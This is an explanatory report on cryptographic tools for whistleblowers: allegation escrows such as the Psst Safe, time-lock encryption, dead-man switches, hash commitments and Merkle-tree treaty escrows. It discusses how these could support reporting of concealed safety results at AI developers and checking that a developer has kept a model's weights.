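In Arun and colleagues' Secure Allegation Escrow, several organizations run the escrow together, and compromising fewer than half of them reveals nothing about the reports, the accusers or the accused. No single organization can read the reports to check for matches, so the organizations jointly compute a code from the name of the accused. The same name always gives the same code, and none of them sees the name. To keep matching fast, the design sometimes reveals which reports match each other before anyone's threshold for release is met. Arun and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to be able to exploit this.

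Each reporter sets a threshold, the number of matching reports, including her own, that must exist before hers comes out. The escrow releases a group of reports only if the group is at least as large as every threshold in it. Suppose three people have accused the same man, with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The escrow releases nothing, because three reports are too few for the person who wants five, the other two reports are too few for the person who wants three, and the person who wants two is then alone. If a fourth person reports with a threshold of 3, the escrow releases the reports with thresholds 2, 3 and 3, because they form a group of three that satisfies everyone in it. The report with threshold 5 stays sealed.

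One cautious reporter can therefore hold up the release of the others' reports. If the third person had chosen 3 instead of 5, all three reports would have come out without a fourth. But the right threshold depends on who is accused. Callisto always used a threshold of two, which gives the best chance of a match. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing her employer or government might want 50, or even 5,000, because one or two fellow accusers would hardly make her safer.

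### Fake reports

Anyone can try to expose real reports by filing a fake one. Suppose a manager suspects that a subordinate has deposited a complaint about him with a threshold of 2. If he gets a friend to deposit a fake complaint with the same threshold, the escrow releases the subordinate's report without a genuine match. Arun and colleagues consider every allegation escrow vulnerable to this, whatever its cryptography.

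Their defence is to tie every report to a real identity. A user proves who she is to a certifying authority and registers with the escrow, which issues her a fixed number of one-time credentials for filing reports. When she files, no minority of the organizations can tell whose credential it is. When her report is due for release, a majority can rebuild her identity and pass it to the authority that receives the reports. The manager's friend would therefore reveal his own identity along with the subordinate's. A prober might try to avoid this by setting a threshold so high that his own report is never released, so the design lets a fake report detect only reports that would be released with it.

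Arun and colleagues accept that tying reports to identities deters fake reports only from people who fear the law or public opinion, and they suggest making fake reports a crime. It would be hard to convict an employee who claimed that he had been genuinely worried. Registration also leaves a trace, and an employee who registers the week after an incident is an obvious suspect. Arun and colleagues recommend registering long before there is anything to report, for instance on joining a company. That would work if most employees did it, but an employer that wants no reports has little reason to encourage it.

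### The Psst Safe

Psst, a non-profit founded in September 2024, runs an escrow called the Psst Safe for technology and government workers. TIME reports that the Safe opened in January 2025, on the day of President Trump's second inauguration. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder and lawyer, said the aim was to solve the "first mover problem", in which several insiders share a concern but none wants to speak first.

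A depositor describes her concern in writing. The Safe grew out of Hush Line, an open-source tip line. The form on Hush Line's page *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson* has fields for a contact method and a message but none for attaching files. On the same page, Hush Line advises against taking confidential information from work before talking to a lawyer. Psst says that gathering documents comes later, once its lawyers are involved. Psst accepts partial information and concerns that the depositor is not sure are valid.

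The depositor can ask for a lawyer at once, in which case Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days, or ask to hear from one only if someone else deposits something related. CJR's *Whisper Networking* (February 2025) says she could also leave her information locked in the vault with no further action, but GIJN's later *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* says that a similar archiving option was not yet working. She can remain anonymous to Psst as long as she gives a contact address that does not identify her. If her report matches another, the lawyers speak to each person separately, and neither learns who the other is unless both agree.

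Psst's matching was still basic at the end of 2025. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that its five employees still did the matching themselves while the organization developed an algorithm to take over. Depositors choose from lists, and the company name and area of work stay unencrypted so that the legal team can compare them. The legal team also holds the key to the encrypted parts. TIME pointed out that an opponent could sue Psst for that key, and that legal privilege protects the deposits only against people who respect the law. Psst says it will fight any attempt to force it to hand over deposits.

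In its first year, Psst received about 100 requests for support, including deposits in the Safe from 55 employees. Gibson told GIJN that the system had found at least one match, that most people had wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and that she hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year. Another whistleblower support group, The Signals Network, received 556 requests in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and directly supported 79 people, according to its *2025* (2026). According to its *Awareness & More People Speaking Up* (2026), requests more than tripled again in early 2026, and partner organizations saw similar trends.

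A single match from 55 deposits is about what one would expect. Fifty-five deposits make 1,485 possible pairs, and if depositors were spread evenly over 1,500 combinations of company and area of work, about one pair would match. Doubling the deposits would roughly quadruple the pairs, so an escrow that produces very few matches at first can produce them much faster as it grows. In practice deposits will cluster at a few large companies, which makes matches more likely.

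Psst's best-known cases did not depend on matching. In its first case, it represented a group of former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to cut emissions. Gibson said that because they came forward as a group, Microsoft could not immediately tell who had supplied the information, but neither TIME nor GIJN says that the Safe brought them together. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner Meta under his own name with a lawyer Psst had helped him find.

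### Harvard's prototype

Under Psst's current arrangement, a depositor has to trust that the lawyers will not read her report early and that nobody will make them. The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard worked with Psst in 2025 on software that would remove the need for that trust. Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes how it works:

1. The depositor labels her report with the company and the type of issue. Her device encrypts the report so that only the intended recipient, such as Psst, can decrypt it.
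2. Her device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to independent servers run by different organizations.
3. When enough reports with the same labels have arrived, each server sends its fragments to the recipient.
4. If enough servers have done so, the recipient's device rebuilds the reports and decrypts them.

The servers could not read a report even if they all conspired, because of the encryption in the first step. The recipient could not read it early unless it persuaded several servers to break the rules. The system tolerates a server that withholds its fragment or sends a forged one, and the recipient can identify that server. Unlike in a Secure Allegation Escrow, the recipient chooses the threshold, so a depositor who would feel safe only in a group of ten has to accept Psst's threshold.

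The lab also tried secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware lets a depositor's device verify that the published matching program is running before she sends anything. She then has to trust the manufacturer. Trapp notes that some manufacturers have a history of vulnerabilities, and suggests combining hardware from several makers with the splitting of reports among servers. Arun and colleagues would also use such hardware as a second line of defence, in case attackers took control of most of the organizations.

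The Applied Social Media Lab has published the code as a prototype. It defines a match as two reports with the same company and the same issue label, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". Labels are a crude measure of similarity, because two reports about AI safety at one company may be unrelated, and two accounts of the same cover-up will not match if one depositor chooses "fraud" and the other "AI safety". Psst's staff can notice these problems today because they compare reports themselves. Gibson has sketched a version in which a private language model would do the matching. The model could catch such cases, but it would have to process the contents of every report.

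### When waiting for others is better than speaking openly

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) compares a sealed joint statement with speaking openly. In its model, people sign a statement privately, and an administrator publishes all the names together if enough people sign and none if they don't. Some people, called the vanguard, will take part whatever happens. Everyone else gains something from having spoken, suffers less harm from exposure as the published group grows, and loses a little by signing even if the statement never appears.

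In his main example, speaking out is worth 0.4 to a person and exposure costs 1 minus the share of the relevant population that is named. Signing costs 0.02, and the administrator publishes if 60% sign. A number between 0 and 1 describes how favourable conditions are. At 0.63, the vanguard is 47.8% of the population, and 70.4% would be named if everyone available joined. An undecided person then faces these payoffs:

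| How many of the other undecided people join | Speaking openly | Signing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.122 | −0.02 |
| Just enough to reach 60% | 0 | −0.02 |
| All | +0.104 | +0.084 |
| Average over all possibilities | −0.009 | +0.004 |

The average matters because Cashman shows that when people each have a slightly different impression of the conditions, someone on the borderline acts as if every level of participation by the others were equally likely. She therefore signs the sealed statement, but stays silent if she has to speak openly. People take part when conditions are above 0.618 for the sealed statement and above 0.643 for open speech, so the sealed statement makes a difference only in the narrow band between those values. Cashman made up these numbers to illustrate the model.

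The advantage disappears in several situations:

- The opposition can punish a large group as easily as a small one. Signing then only adds a cost.
- The vanguard is already large enough to reach the threshold, so nobody needs protection from a failed attempt.
- Signing is too much trouble. In a second example, with a vanguard of 20% and a threshold of 70%, the advantage is gone once signing costs about 0.094.
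- The administrator publishes the names even when too few people sign. The scheme is then worse than open speech by exactly the cost of signing.
- People do not trust the administrator. With a signing cost of 0.06 in the second example, Cashman's formula implies that the sealed statement beats open speech only if a signer is more than 96% sure that the administrator is honest.

The last figure is high because a person whose name leaks is exposed with only the vanguard beside her, and she takes that risk for a small advantage. This high figure supports the work by Arun and colleagues and the Harvard lab to remove the single trustee. Some signers may also be infiltrators who disown the statement as soon as it appears. If 60 people are enough to be safe and up to 10 might recant, the administrator should wait for 70.

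Cashman suggests collective whistleblowing as one use of the model, with reporters who are legally protected or already public going first. But he says a different model is needed when a single report is enough, or when only the first reporter receives a reward, as under the False Claims Act. In those cases, other people's participation may make an employee less willing to report.

### Would a match come at an AI developer?

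The best argument for using an escrow at AI developers is that technology companies increasingly limit employees to seeing their own part of the work, as Jones reports. Gibson told CJR about three people at Meta who each knew something about how the company moderated posts during the war in Gaza. Two were working with different journalists and one with a civil society group, and the story never came out. Matching by company and area of work might have brought them together. Callisto's requirement that two people name the same attacker would be too strict here, because people who know about different parts of a problem may describe it differently.

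Other problems at an AI developer may be known to only a handful of people, such as an alarming test result that managers leave out of a safety report. Suppose four employees know, one of them deposits a report, and each of the other three has a 5% chance of doing the same. The chance of a match is 14%. If the escrow requires three matching reports instead of two, the chance falls to 0.7%. If 50 colleagues know about the problem, the chance of at least one match is 92%. An escrow therefore works best for problems that are widely known inside a company, where it is also harder to work out who talked. If two of the four employees match and their information is released without names, the company still has only four suspects.

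A fake report would also be more damaging in such a small group. Psst accepts anonymous deposits, so it cannot use identity as a deterrent the way Arun and colleagues propose. It would not tell a fake depositor who the other person was, but it might reveal that there had been a match. The company would then know that at least one of the other three had reported.

Matches can also come too late. The student in Callisto's account waited months for hers, and a company could release a model well within that time. If the depositor's own evidence is strong, waiting for a colleague only delays the warning, and she would do better to talk to a lawyer immediately. Most of Psst's early users asked to do that.

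For an employee of an AI developer, one clear advantage of an allegation escrow over an insurance file is that it can work with very little information. The Harvard system needs only the two labels to find a match, and a useful report could state that a weapons-related test gave an alarming result and that managers concealed it, without describing the method. Model weights would add nothing to such a report. However, the software cannot stop a depositor from typing a hazardous finding into the message, which Psst's lawyers could then read. In the Harvard system, the finding would stay encrypted until a match, and then a readable copy would appear on the recipient's device.

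## Time-locked encryption, which releases a secret without a trustee

Every escrow described so far relies on people who hold a file or its key, and an opponent can sue them, hack them or persuade them to open it early. Timed-release encryption is meant to remove the need for such people. The owner encrypts a file so that it becomes readable after a set time, and once it is encrypted, even she cannot stop the release. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes two methods, a puzzle that takes a computer a predictable time to solve and a set of agents who publish keys on a schedule.

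### A puzzle that more computers cannot speed up

The simplest puzzle would be a file encrypted with a short key that readers must guess. This doesn't reliably delay release, because a thousand computers can try keys a thousand times as fast as one, and a lucky guess can open the file early. Rivest and colleagues needed a puzzle whose steps must be done one after another, so that adding computers would not speed it up.

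Their puzzle uses a number n, the product of two large secret primes. The solver takes a starting number such as 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this with the remainder for a set number of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The setter adds the final number to the key of the encrypted file and publishes the sum. Anyone who finishes the squarings can subtract the final number to recover the key.

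A toy puzzle with n = 253 that starts from 2 and takes ten squarings gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. (The third is 3 because 16 × 16 = 256, which leaves 3 after division by 253.) If the file's key is 100, the setter publishes 171, the sum of the key and the last result.

The setter has to know the answer in advance, and she has a shortcut because she knows that 253 = 11 × 23. She first computes (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. By Euler's theorem, 2^220 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 253, so she can subtract multiples of 220 from any exponent of 2. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024, which reduces to 144, so the answer is 2^144 modulo 253. She multiplies 2^16, which is 9 modulo 253, by 2^128, which is 36, and gets 324, or 71 modulo 253.

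The setter saves very little with ten squarings. With a million, she would need only a few dozen operations, because the exponent would still be below 220, while everyone else would need the full million. The number 253 is easy to factor, so a real puzzle uses primes hundreds of digits long. Rivest and colleagues knew of no faster way to solve the puzzle without the primes than to do the squarings, though they did not prove that none exists. The setter also has to erase the primes, or someone could force her to open the file early.

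### The 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

In 1999 Rivest set such a puzzle for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The solution would open a time capsule, and he wanted solving the puzzle to take 35 years. He explains how he chose its size in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, and arrived at about 80 trillion squarings.

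Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019, 15 years early. Rivest's 2019 slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, give the computing time as three years and three months. Fabrot used one core of his home computer and a faster arithmetic library than the one in Rivest's Java program. WIRED's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* reports that he told only close friends, because anyone with a better processor could have overtaken him. A team led by Simon Peffers, a former Intel engineer, started in mid-March 2019 with an FPGA, a chip its user configures for a single task, and finished about two months later, on 10 May.

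Fabrot's computer therefore did about 780,000 squarings a second, some 15 times the speed Rivest had assumed for the year Fabrot started. Peffers's chip did about 15 million, more than 200 times the assumed speed for 2019. Rivest told My TechDecisions (2019) that the 80 trillion squarings remained unavoidable, but that the resources needed for each had fallen much more than he predicted. He also said in his talk that the estimate was right to within a factor of two. That is true of the total time until the puzzle was solved, but more than 16 of those 20 years had passed before Fabrot started.

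A time-lock puzzle sets how much computation is needed to release a secret, so the release date depends on when someone starts. Rivest and colleagues pointed out that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer working on it for ten years, and that if nobody starts for five years, the solution comes after fifteen. They thought puzzles suited delays of less than a month, and preferred trusted agents where the date matters. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), Rivest's replacement puzzle should take "(at least)" 15 years.

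The uncertainty is worse for a whistleblower than it was for MIT, because the people she fears may own the best hardware. Rivest and colleagues expected intelligence agencies to have only slightly faster machines than the public, but in 2019 the FPGA was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's home computer. If a puzzle took a supporter's home computer a year, an opponent with such a chip could solve it in less than three weeks, then read the file and prepare a response long before the public saw it.

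### A network that publishes keys on schedule

Rivest and colleagues' other method does not have this problem. It relies on agents who would never see the user's file. Each agent would publish a new secret value at regular intervals, for example every hour, and the user would encrypt her key so that only the values due at a chosen hour could unlock it. She could use secret sharing to spread the key over several agents, so that the method would still work if a few were lost or corrupted.

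Most of this now exists. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, has run a network since 2019 that publishes random numbers for uses such as blockchains and gambling. Its software is drand, short for "distributed randomness". Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, in *tlock*, showed that these published values can double as decryption keys:

1. The operators jointly create a signing key. Each holds a share and nobody ever holds the whole key, but they publish a matching public key.
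2. The network works in numbered rounds, in its fast version one every three seconds. A date one year away is 10,512,000 rounds ahead.
3. The owner uses the public key to encrypt her file's key to the number of that future round. She does not have to contact the network.
4. When the round arrives, enough operators sign its number. The combined signature is the decryption key for everything locked to that round, and anyone can download it.

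The operators do not know which files exist, so nobody can order them to hand one over. To keep one file locked, they would have to withhold the round's signature from everyone.

The owner still has to trust the operators as a group. If a threshold of them pool their shares, they can compute every future key and open every file at once, as drand's *Security Model* acknowledges. If too many are offline, the network stops until they return. When Gailly and colleagues wrote, there were 23 nodes and a threshold of 13. drand's *Join us as a partner!* now describes a coalition of 15 organizations. drand recommends that operators replace their shares often, so that stolen shares stop being useful. But the underlying secret stays the same, so a threshold of operators who kept their old shares could still rebuild it.

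The software can also fail. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw that the developers introduced in June 2024 and an operator reported in February 2025. Any operator could issue commands on behalf of the others, so a rogue one could have repeatedly reorganized the group, expelling members and lowering the threshold, until he could recover the whole key. McClurg says nobody exploited the flaw on a major installation, because the expulsions would have been obvious. The developers issued a fix within a day. But if an attack had succeeded, an owner who had locked a file in 2023 could not have withdrawn it. Quantum computers are a longer-term danger. Gailly and colleagues say that one powerful enough to break the scheme would compromise all the encrypted data, whatever release date the owner had chosen.

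A network can also close before the release date arrives. In March 2023 the League launched fastnet, the first of its main networks to support timelock encryption, and drand (2023) announced the feature as ready for general use. Within months, users found that fastnet's signatures did not follow a technical standard. This was not a security problem, but the League voted to replace the network. Romailler (2023), in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*, warned that the operators would delete their shares and that nobody would then be able to open files locked to a date after the closure. The League did not know who its users were, so it could not warn them individually. It first planned to close fastnet in December 2023, and drand later gave 31 October 2024 as the deadline for moving. Anyone who had locked an archive to 2030 and then been jailed could not have re-encrypted it.

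### Why a time lock is not a dead-man switch

A time lock responds only to the passage of time. The essay *Time-lock encryption* says it is hard to imagine how abstract mathematics could "observe an assassination". An owner might try to get around this by distributing her archive locked until the end of January, then, near the end of that month, distributing a new version locked until the end of February. If the versions stop coming, people will know that something has happened to her.

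But the January copies still open on 31 January. If any recipient has kept one, its contents become public while she is alive and unharmed. Retaliation then makes no difference to the release, so the threat of release does not protect her.

drand's announcement nevertheless suggested using its timelock as a "deadman's switch" for a bitcoin fortune, by encrypting the private key and giving the result to one's heirs. That works because the owner can move the coins to a new address before the date, as Gailly and colleagues note, and the old key then unlocks an empty account. A whistleblower has no such remedy, because she cannot change the facts in her documents before they become readable.

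A whistleblower could instead give the time-locked file to one friend and take it back each month. In *Quantum Time Capsules & Unknown Recipient Encryption*, Unruh (2013) describes a man who is about to meet the mafia. He leaves a friend a capsule that takes two days to open, and collects it after one if he survives. He can see whether the friend has opened a physical capsule, but he cannot tell whether the friend has copied a file. Lutomirski (2013), in *Sealed States And Quantum Blackmail*, says that ordinary cryptography cannot solve this. Both propose encoding the message in quantum states, which nobody can copy. In *Revocable Quantum Timed-Release Encryption*, Unruh shows that the sender could then take back the message before the time is up, with proof that the recipient has lost all access to it. The friend would have to store and return a delicate quantum state.

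Time locks suit an owner who has decided to publish on a certain date and wants to make sure that nobody can prevent it. Threatening her after she has distributed the file is pointless, because she cannot cancel the release. For the same reason, she cannot change her mind, even if her employer corrects the wrongdoing before that date.

### False triggers

If a secret is to be released only when something happens to its owner, a machine or a person must hold something back while she is well. Software like Johnson's can do this, but it cannot distinguish a murder from a stroke or a lost password.

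Suppose an owner has to check in once a month and has a 1% chance of missing any one check-in. Over five years, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Requiring two misses in a row would cut the chance to about 0.6% if misses were independent, but someone who is in hospital or in jail on the first date is quite likely to be there on the second. It would also delay the release by a month after a real death. With a shorter interval, such as the reset every day or two that a reader of Schneier's blog suggested, a weekend without a connection could be enough to publish everything.

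A switch can also fail to release its secret. If nobody pays for the rented server after the owner's arrest, the provider may shut it down before the program runs. Another reader of the blog imagined prosecutors offering a captured owner 10 years in prison instead of 30 for showing them how to operate the switch. Such an offer would not work against a time lock, because she would have no control over the release.

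A grace period can reduce accidental releases. The switch first alerts the owner and a few friends, and publishes the key only if nobody cancels within, say, two weeks. But this makes the friends trustees, and an opponent who finds one of them can have the release cancelled.

### A machine that anyone can inspect, or a lawyer with instructions

In July 2013, after Greenwald's claims about Snowden's arrangement, members of a cryptography mailing list argued about how to make such a threat believable. Salz (2013), in *Snowden "fabricated digital keys" to get access*, thought this was easy because a lawyer or paid confidant could hold the key, with instructions to disclose it if something happened, without any online mechanism.

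StealthMonger preferred to use a robot running published code rather than a lawyer. Anyone could inspect the robot and confirm that it held a secret, which it would release if the owner's signed messages stopped. Instructions to a lawyer allow no such check, and an adversary who learns the lawyer's name can interfere with him. In the sample design, the robot controlled access to a secret file, so whoever controlled the computer could read the file. StealthMonger conceded that this design was not cryptographically strong.

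Jerry Leichter, replying to StealthMonger, called the choice between a lawyer and a robot "a false dichotomy". Leichter argued that a robot would be even easier to interfere with than a lawyer, because it has to run on a machine somewhere. He added that published code shows only that such machines could exist in unknown places, and that finding one lawyer with instructions shows just as well that other lawyers might have them. Philipp Gühring, also replying to StealthMonger, suggested splitting the key among trusted people who were hard to discover. Each would also hold the complete encrypted backups and would act if they believed the owner was dead or imprisoned.

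Leichter was right about a single machine, because an adversary has to find it to be sure what it is running, and can then unplug it. A threshold network could come closer to StealthMonger's robot. Gailly and colleagues describe an extension in which the operators sign a stated condition instead of a round number, releasing the key only when the condition is true. If the condition were that the owner had sent no signed message for 90 days, an adversary could read the rule in advance and would have to stop many operators at once to disable it. The network would be more believable than an unnamed lawyer, but it would still release the key if the owner were in a coma, whereas a lawyer could telephone the hospital. Gühring's trusted people can also ask questions, and an adversary would have to find several of them, but they might disagree about what had happened or decide to do nothing.

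### A lock that nobody can stop

Owners want an unstoppable release because it defeats an opponent who can silence or coerce people. Such a release is unsuitable for model weights or a hazardous finding. A false trigger of the kind that has a 45% chance over five years would embarrass an employer whose secrets were merely damaging, but it would permanently give model weights to anyone who had downloaded the archive.

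Circumstances can change after a file is locked. An employee might lock up a working method from a weapons-related test for two years, expecting her employer to fix the problem by then. If she learns after one year that no fix is possible, or that the method is easier to use than she thought, the file will still open on schedule. If the network's key leaks, it will open sooner. A time-lock puzzle would let whoever had the fastest hardware read the finding first, and a public network would let everyone read it within the same three seconds, so the people trying to protect the public would get no head start.

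Gailly and colleagues mention one way to narrow the audience. The owner encrypts the file to a chosen recipient, such as a regulator, before applying the time lock, so only that recipient can read it after the date. This is much safer for the public, provided that nobody steals the regulator's key. It also prevents the regulator from acting during the delay, which makes little sense for a warning about a danger. The whistleblower could send the regulator the warning today, without the method. If the method ever has to leave the developer, someone should be able to refuse its release even after the trigger has occurred, and a time lock makes that impossible.

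## Sealed commitments that leave the evidence where it is

To time-lock a file, an employee has to take a copy of it away from the developer. She can avoid this by leaving the document where it is and taking only a commitment to it. Suppose she fears that managers will rewrite a test report. She could proceed in five steps:

1. Her computer generates a random value of 256 bits, joins it to the report and hashes the two together.
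2. She sends the hash to an independent party, such as a notary, who records the date it arrived.
3. She keeps the random value and a note of what the report is and where her employer stores it, but no copy of the report.
4. Later, a court or regulator orders the employer to produce the report.
5. She hands over the random value. Anyone can now hash it together with the report that the employer produced and compare the result with the deposited hash.

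WikiLeaks also published commitments, in October 2016, but it held the documents itself. Here the opponent holds the document.

If the hashes match, nobody has changed the report since the deposit, and the employer can hardly say she forged it, because it came from the employer's own files. A mismatch is much weaker evidence. The employer may have altered the report, or she may have hashed something else. A dishonest employee could deposit 64 random characters and accuse her employer of tampering. Software can also cause a mismatch by saving the file in a new format without changing a word. She can reduce that risk by hashing only the plain text and noting exactly how she did it.

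### Why the random value matters

In a 2012 post for the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, computer scientist Ed Felten explained the danger of hashing without a random value. His example was a US Social Security number, which has nine digits and so only a billion possible values. A laptop can hash them all "in less time than it takes you to get a cup of coffee" and see which result matches.

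A test report is much harder to guess than a nine-digit number, but the employer already holds a copy. If it has 10 million files averaging 1 megabyte and can hash 500 megabytes a second, it can check all of them against a published hash in less than six hours. A match would identify the file, and the employer's access logs would show who had opened it.

The random value prevents this, because the employer would have to try every file with each of about 10^77 possible values. It works only if it is well generated and its owner keeps it secret, as Felten agreed when the security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that people usually store such values in the open next to the hash. But if the employee loses the value, nobody can check her commitment, so she might leave a second copy with her lawyer.

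### Who records the date

Anthropic, an AI developer, already uses commitments for hazardous findings. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published hashes of some of the documents describing the flaws. They promised to publish each document once the disclosure process was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

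Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). An entry shows only a hash and a date until the software's maintainers receive a report. Anthropic adds its severity rating after sending the report, and names the project only when the time allowed for a fix has run out. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a reader can check an entry by downloading the document and comparing its hash with the one in the ledger. The document follows a fixed layout, down to the order of the fields and the absence of spaces between them.

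The dates are less reliable than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records, and the company says they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. This matters little for a list of software flaws, but in a dispute over whether a report existed before a product launch, a date recorded by one side would be very weak evidence. A date recorded by an outside party proves that the document existed by that day, though the document may be much older.

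Anthropic also decides what readers see. It never removes a hash, but if it retracts a publication it can withhold the document again, leaving readers with a hash they cannot check.

### The escrow for nuclear declarations

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a commitment scheme for nuclear talks with North Korea. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons, but North Korea feared that if the talks failed, the United States would be left with a list of targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would write the full declaration at the start, publish only a commitment to it, and open it site by site as talks and inspections progressed.

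With a single hash of the whole declaration, nobody could check one site without seeing all of them. Philippe and colleagues therefore use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For four sites, North Korea would build it like this:

1. Hash the entry for each site separately.
2. Join the hashes of sites 1 and 2 and hash the pair, then do the same for sites 3 and 4.
3. Join the two results and hash them into one top hash, which it publishes.

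To open site 4, North Korea reveals that site's entry, the hash of site 3, and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2. The inspectors hash the entry, join the result to the hash of site 3 and hash again, then join that to the combined hash of sites 1 and 2 and hash again. If the result matches the published top hash, the entry was in the original declaration. The inspectors see only hashes of the other entries. Each entry needs its own random value, or the inspectors could test guesses such as "no site here" against the hash of site 3.

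Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to each check. Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) report in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* that checking one stored file out of 10,000 took 14 hashes and about 10 milliseconds. They recorded the top hash and its registration time on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, so the storage company could not alter either of them.

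North Korea could still leave a site out. To make that risky, Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude, or 420 × 360 = 151,200 points. Every point has an entry in the tree, even though they expected only 100 to 200 real sites. If satellites show suspicious activity somewhere, the United States can name the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry declares a site, the two sides schedule an inspection. If it declares none, a special inspection takes place immediately.

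Each entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its location and its status, along with a hash of the inner layer, which lists warheads, missiles and amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer first and the inner one only shortly before an inspection. The outer layer also includes a random number supplied by the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

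Confidence in the rest of the declaration depends on who chooses the sites. Suppose the declaration lists 150 sites and 15 entries are false. Ten inspections at random sites would find at least one false entry about 66% of the time. If North Korea chose the order, it could leave the false entries until last and pass the first 135 inspections. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random selection would give more confidence, but expect that North Korea might prefer to choose, perhaps starting with sites already known.

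*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) traces the idea of such an escrow to a 2005 report by the US National Academies and extends it to individual warheads. Whenever a warhead is moved or sent for inspection or dismantling, its owner adds a commitment linked to the previous one. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data, confirms that the change complies with the treaty. The State Department received a demonstration of a prototype in 2023. Perry accepts that the system depends on accurate records, and argues that the United States and Russia keep such records because an error could mean a lost weapon.

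Both designs also guard against a weak hash method. Someone who can find two documents with the same hash can commit to one and later produce the other. In 2017 researchers created two different PDF files with the same hash under an older method, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several methods, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does, and Perry combines an American method with a Russian one. An employee can similarly deposit two hashes of the same document, made with different methods.

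### When the developer makes the commitment

In the treaty escrow, the party that owns the secrets also makes the commitment, so a mismatch is no longer ambiguous. If an AI developer deposited the top hash of all its safety test records with a regulator every month, it could not blame an employee when a record failed to match. An employee who believed that managers had left an alarming result out of a safety report would only have to tell the regulator which record to ask for, without hashing or copying anything.

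The two layers would suit hazardous findings. The outer layer could state that a weapons-related test had produced a working method, with the date and score, and the inner layer would hold the method. The regulator could establish from the outer layer that the developer had misreported the result, and in most cases nobody would need to open the inner one.

The developer could still leave a test out of the tree. Inspectors in North Korea would have satellites to look for omitted sites, and the nearest equivalent at a developer is an employee who knows the test took place.

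### Proving that a developer still has a model

Model weights, like documents, are useful as evidence only if they still exist. If an employee reports that a model behaved dangerously in March and the developer has since replaced it, investigators can test her claim only if somebody kept the March weights.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of the models it releases for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders cannot check whether a developer has deleted a model. Advocates of preservation have proposed that a developer register a hash of the weights when it archives them, then regularly publish a short proof that it still holds the matching file. This is safer than depositing the weights with a trustee because no copy leaves the developer.

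Publishing the registered hash again each month would not prove that a developer still has the weights, because it could compute the hash once, delete the weights and keep repeating the same 64 characters. The developer has to answer a question that it could not have prepared for. Juels and Kaliski (2013), in *PORs*, describe a simple way for the customer of a storage company to ask such a question. Before handing over a file, she hashes it together with a secret key and keeps the result. Later she reveals the key and asks the company to compute the same hash, which it can do only if it still has the file. However, each key works only once, and the company has to read the whole file every time.

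Their own method, called a proof of retrievability, reads only a small part of the file. The customer encrypts the file and hides random check blocks in it that look the same as the rest. She then asks for a few of them at a time. If the company has lost or damaged 20% of the file, each check block has a one in five chance of exposing it, so 20 blocks miss the damage only about 1% of the time. The customer also adds error-correcting data, which lets her rebuild the file if the damage is too small for the checks to notice. Together, these additions can make the stored file about 15% larger.

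This method assumes that the customer had the file first, but outsiders checking model weights should never have them. A developer could instead encrypt the weights, cut the encrypted file into blocks and register the top hash of a tree built from them. Each month, the developer would publish 300 blocks chosen using a public random number, such as one from drand, along with the hashes needed to check them. If 1% of the blocks were missing, the check would detect the loss 95% of the time. Outsiders couldn't read the published blocks without the key, but the developer could lose the key and still pass every check. Juels and Kaliski mention a scheme in which an auditor also tests whether the storage company still has the key.

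Spot checks suit model weights better than reports. A model missing one block in a million is still good evidence, but a report with one altered sentence may not be, and a random sample would probably miss the change. Reports are small enough to hash in full instead.

The proposal's advocates acknowledge that a developer could register the hash of a file of zeros and preserve that file instead of a model. To prevent this, they suggest that an outside auditor who already has access for safety testing could confirm, without taking a copy, that the registered hash belongs to a real model. The auditor would also need good internal records to establish that the archived model was the one the public had used.

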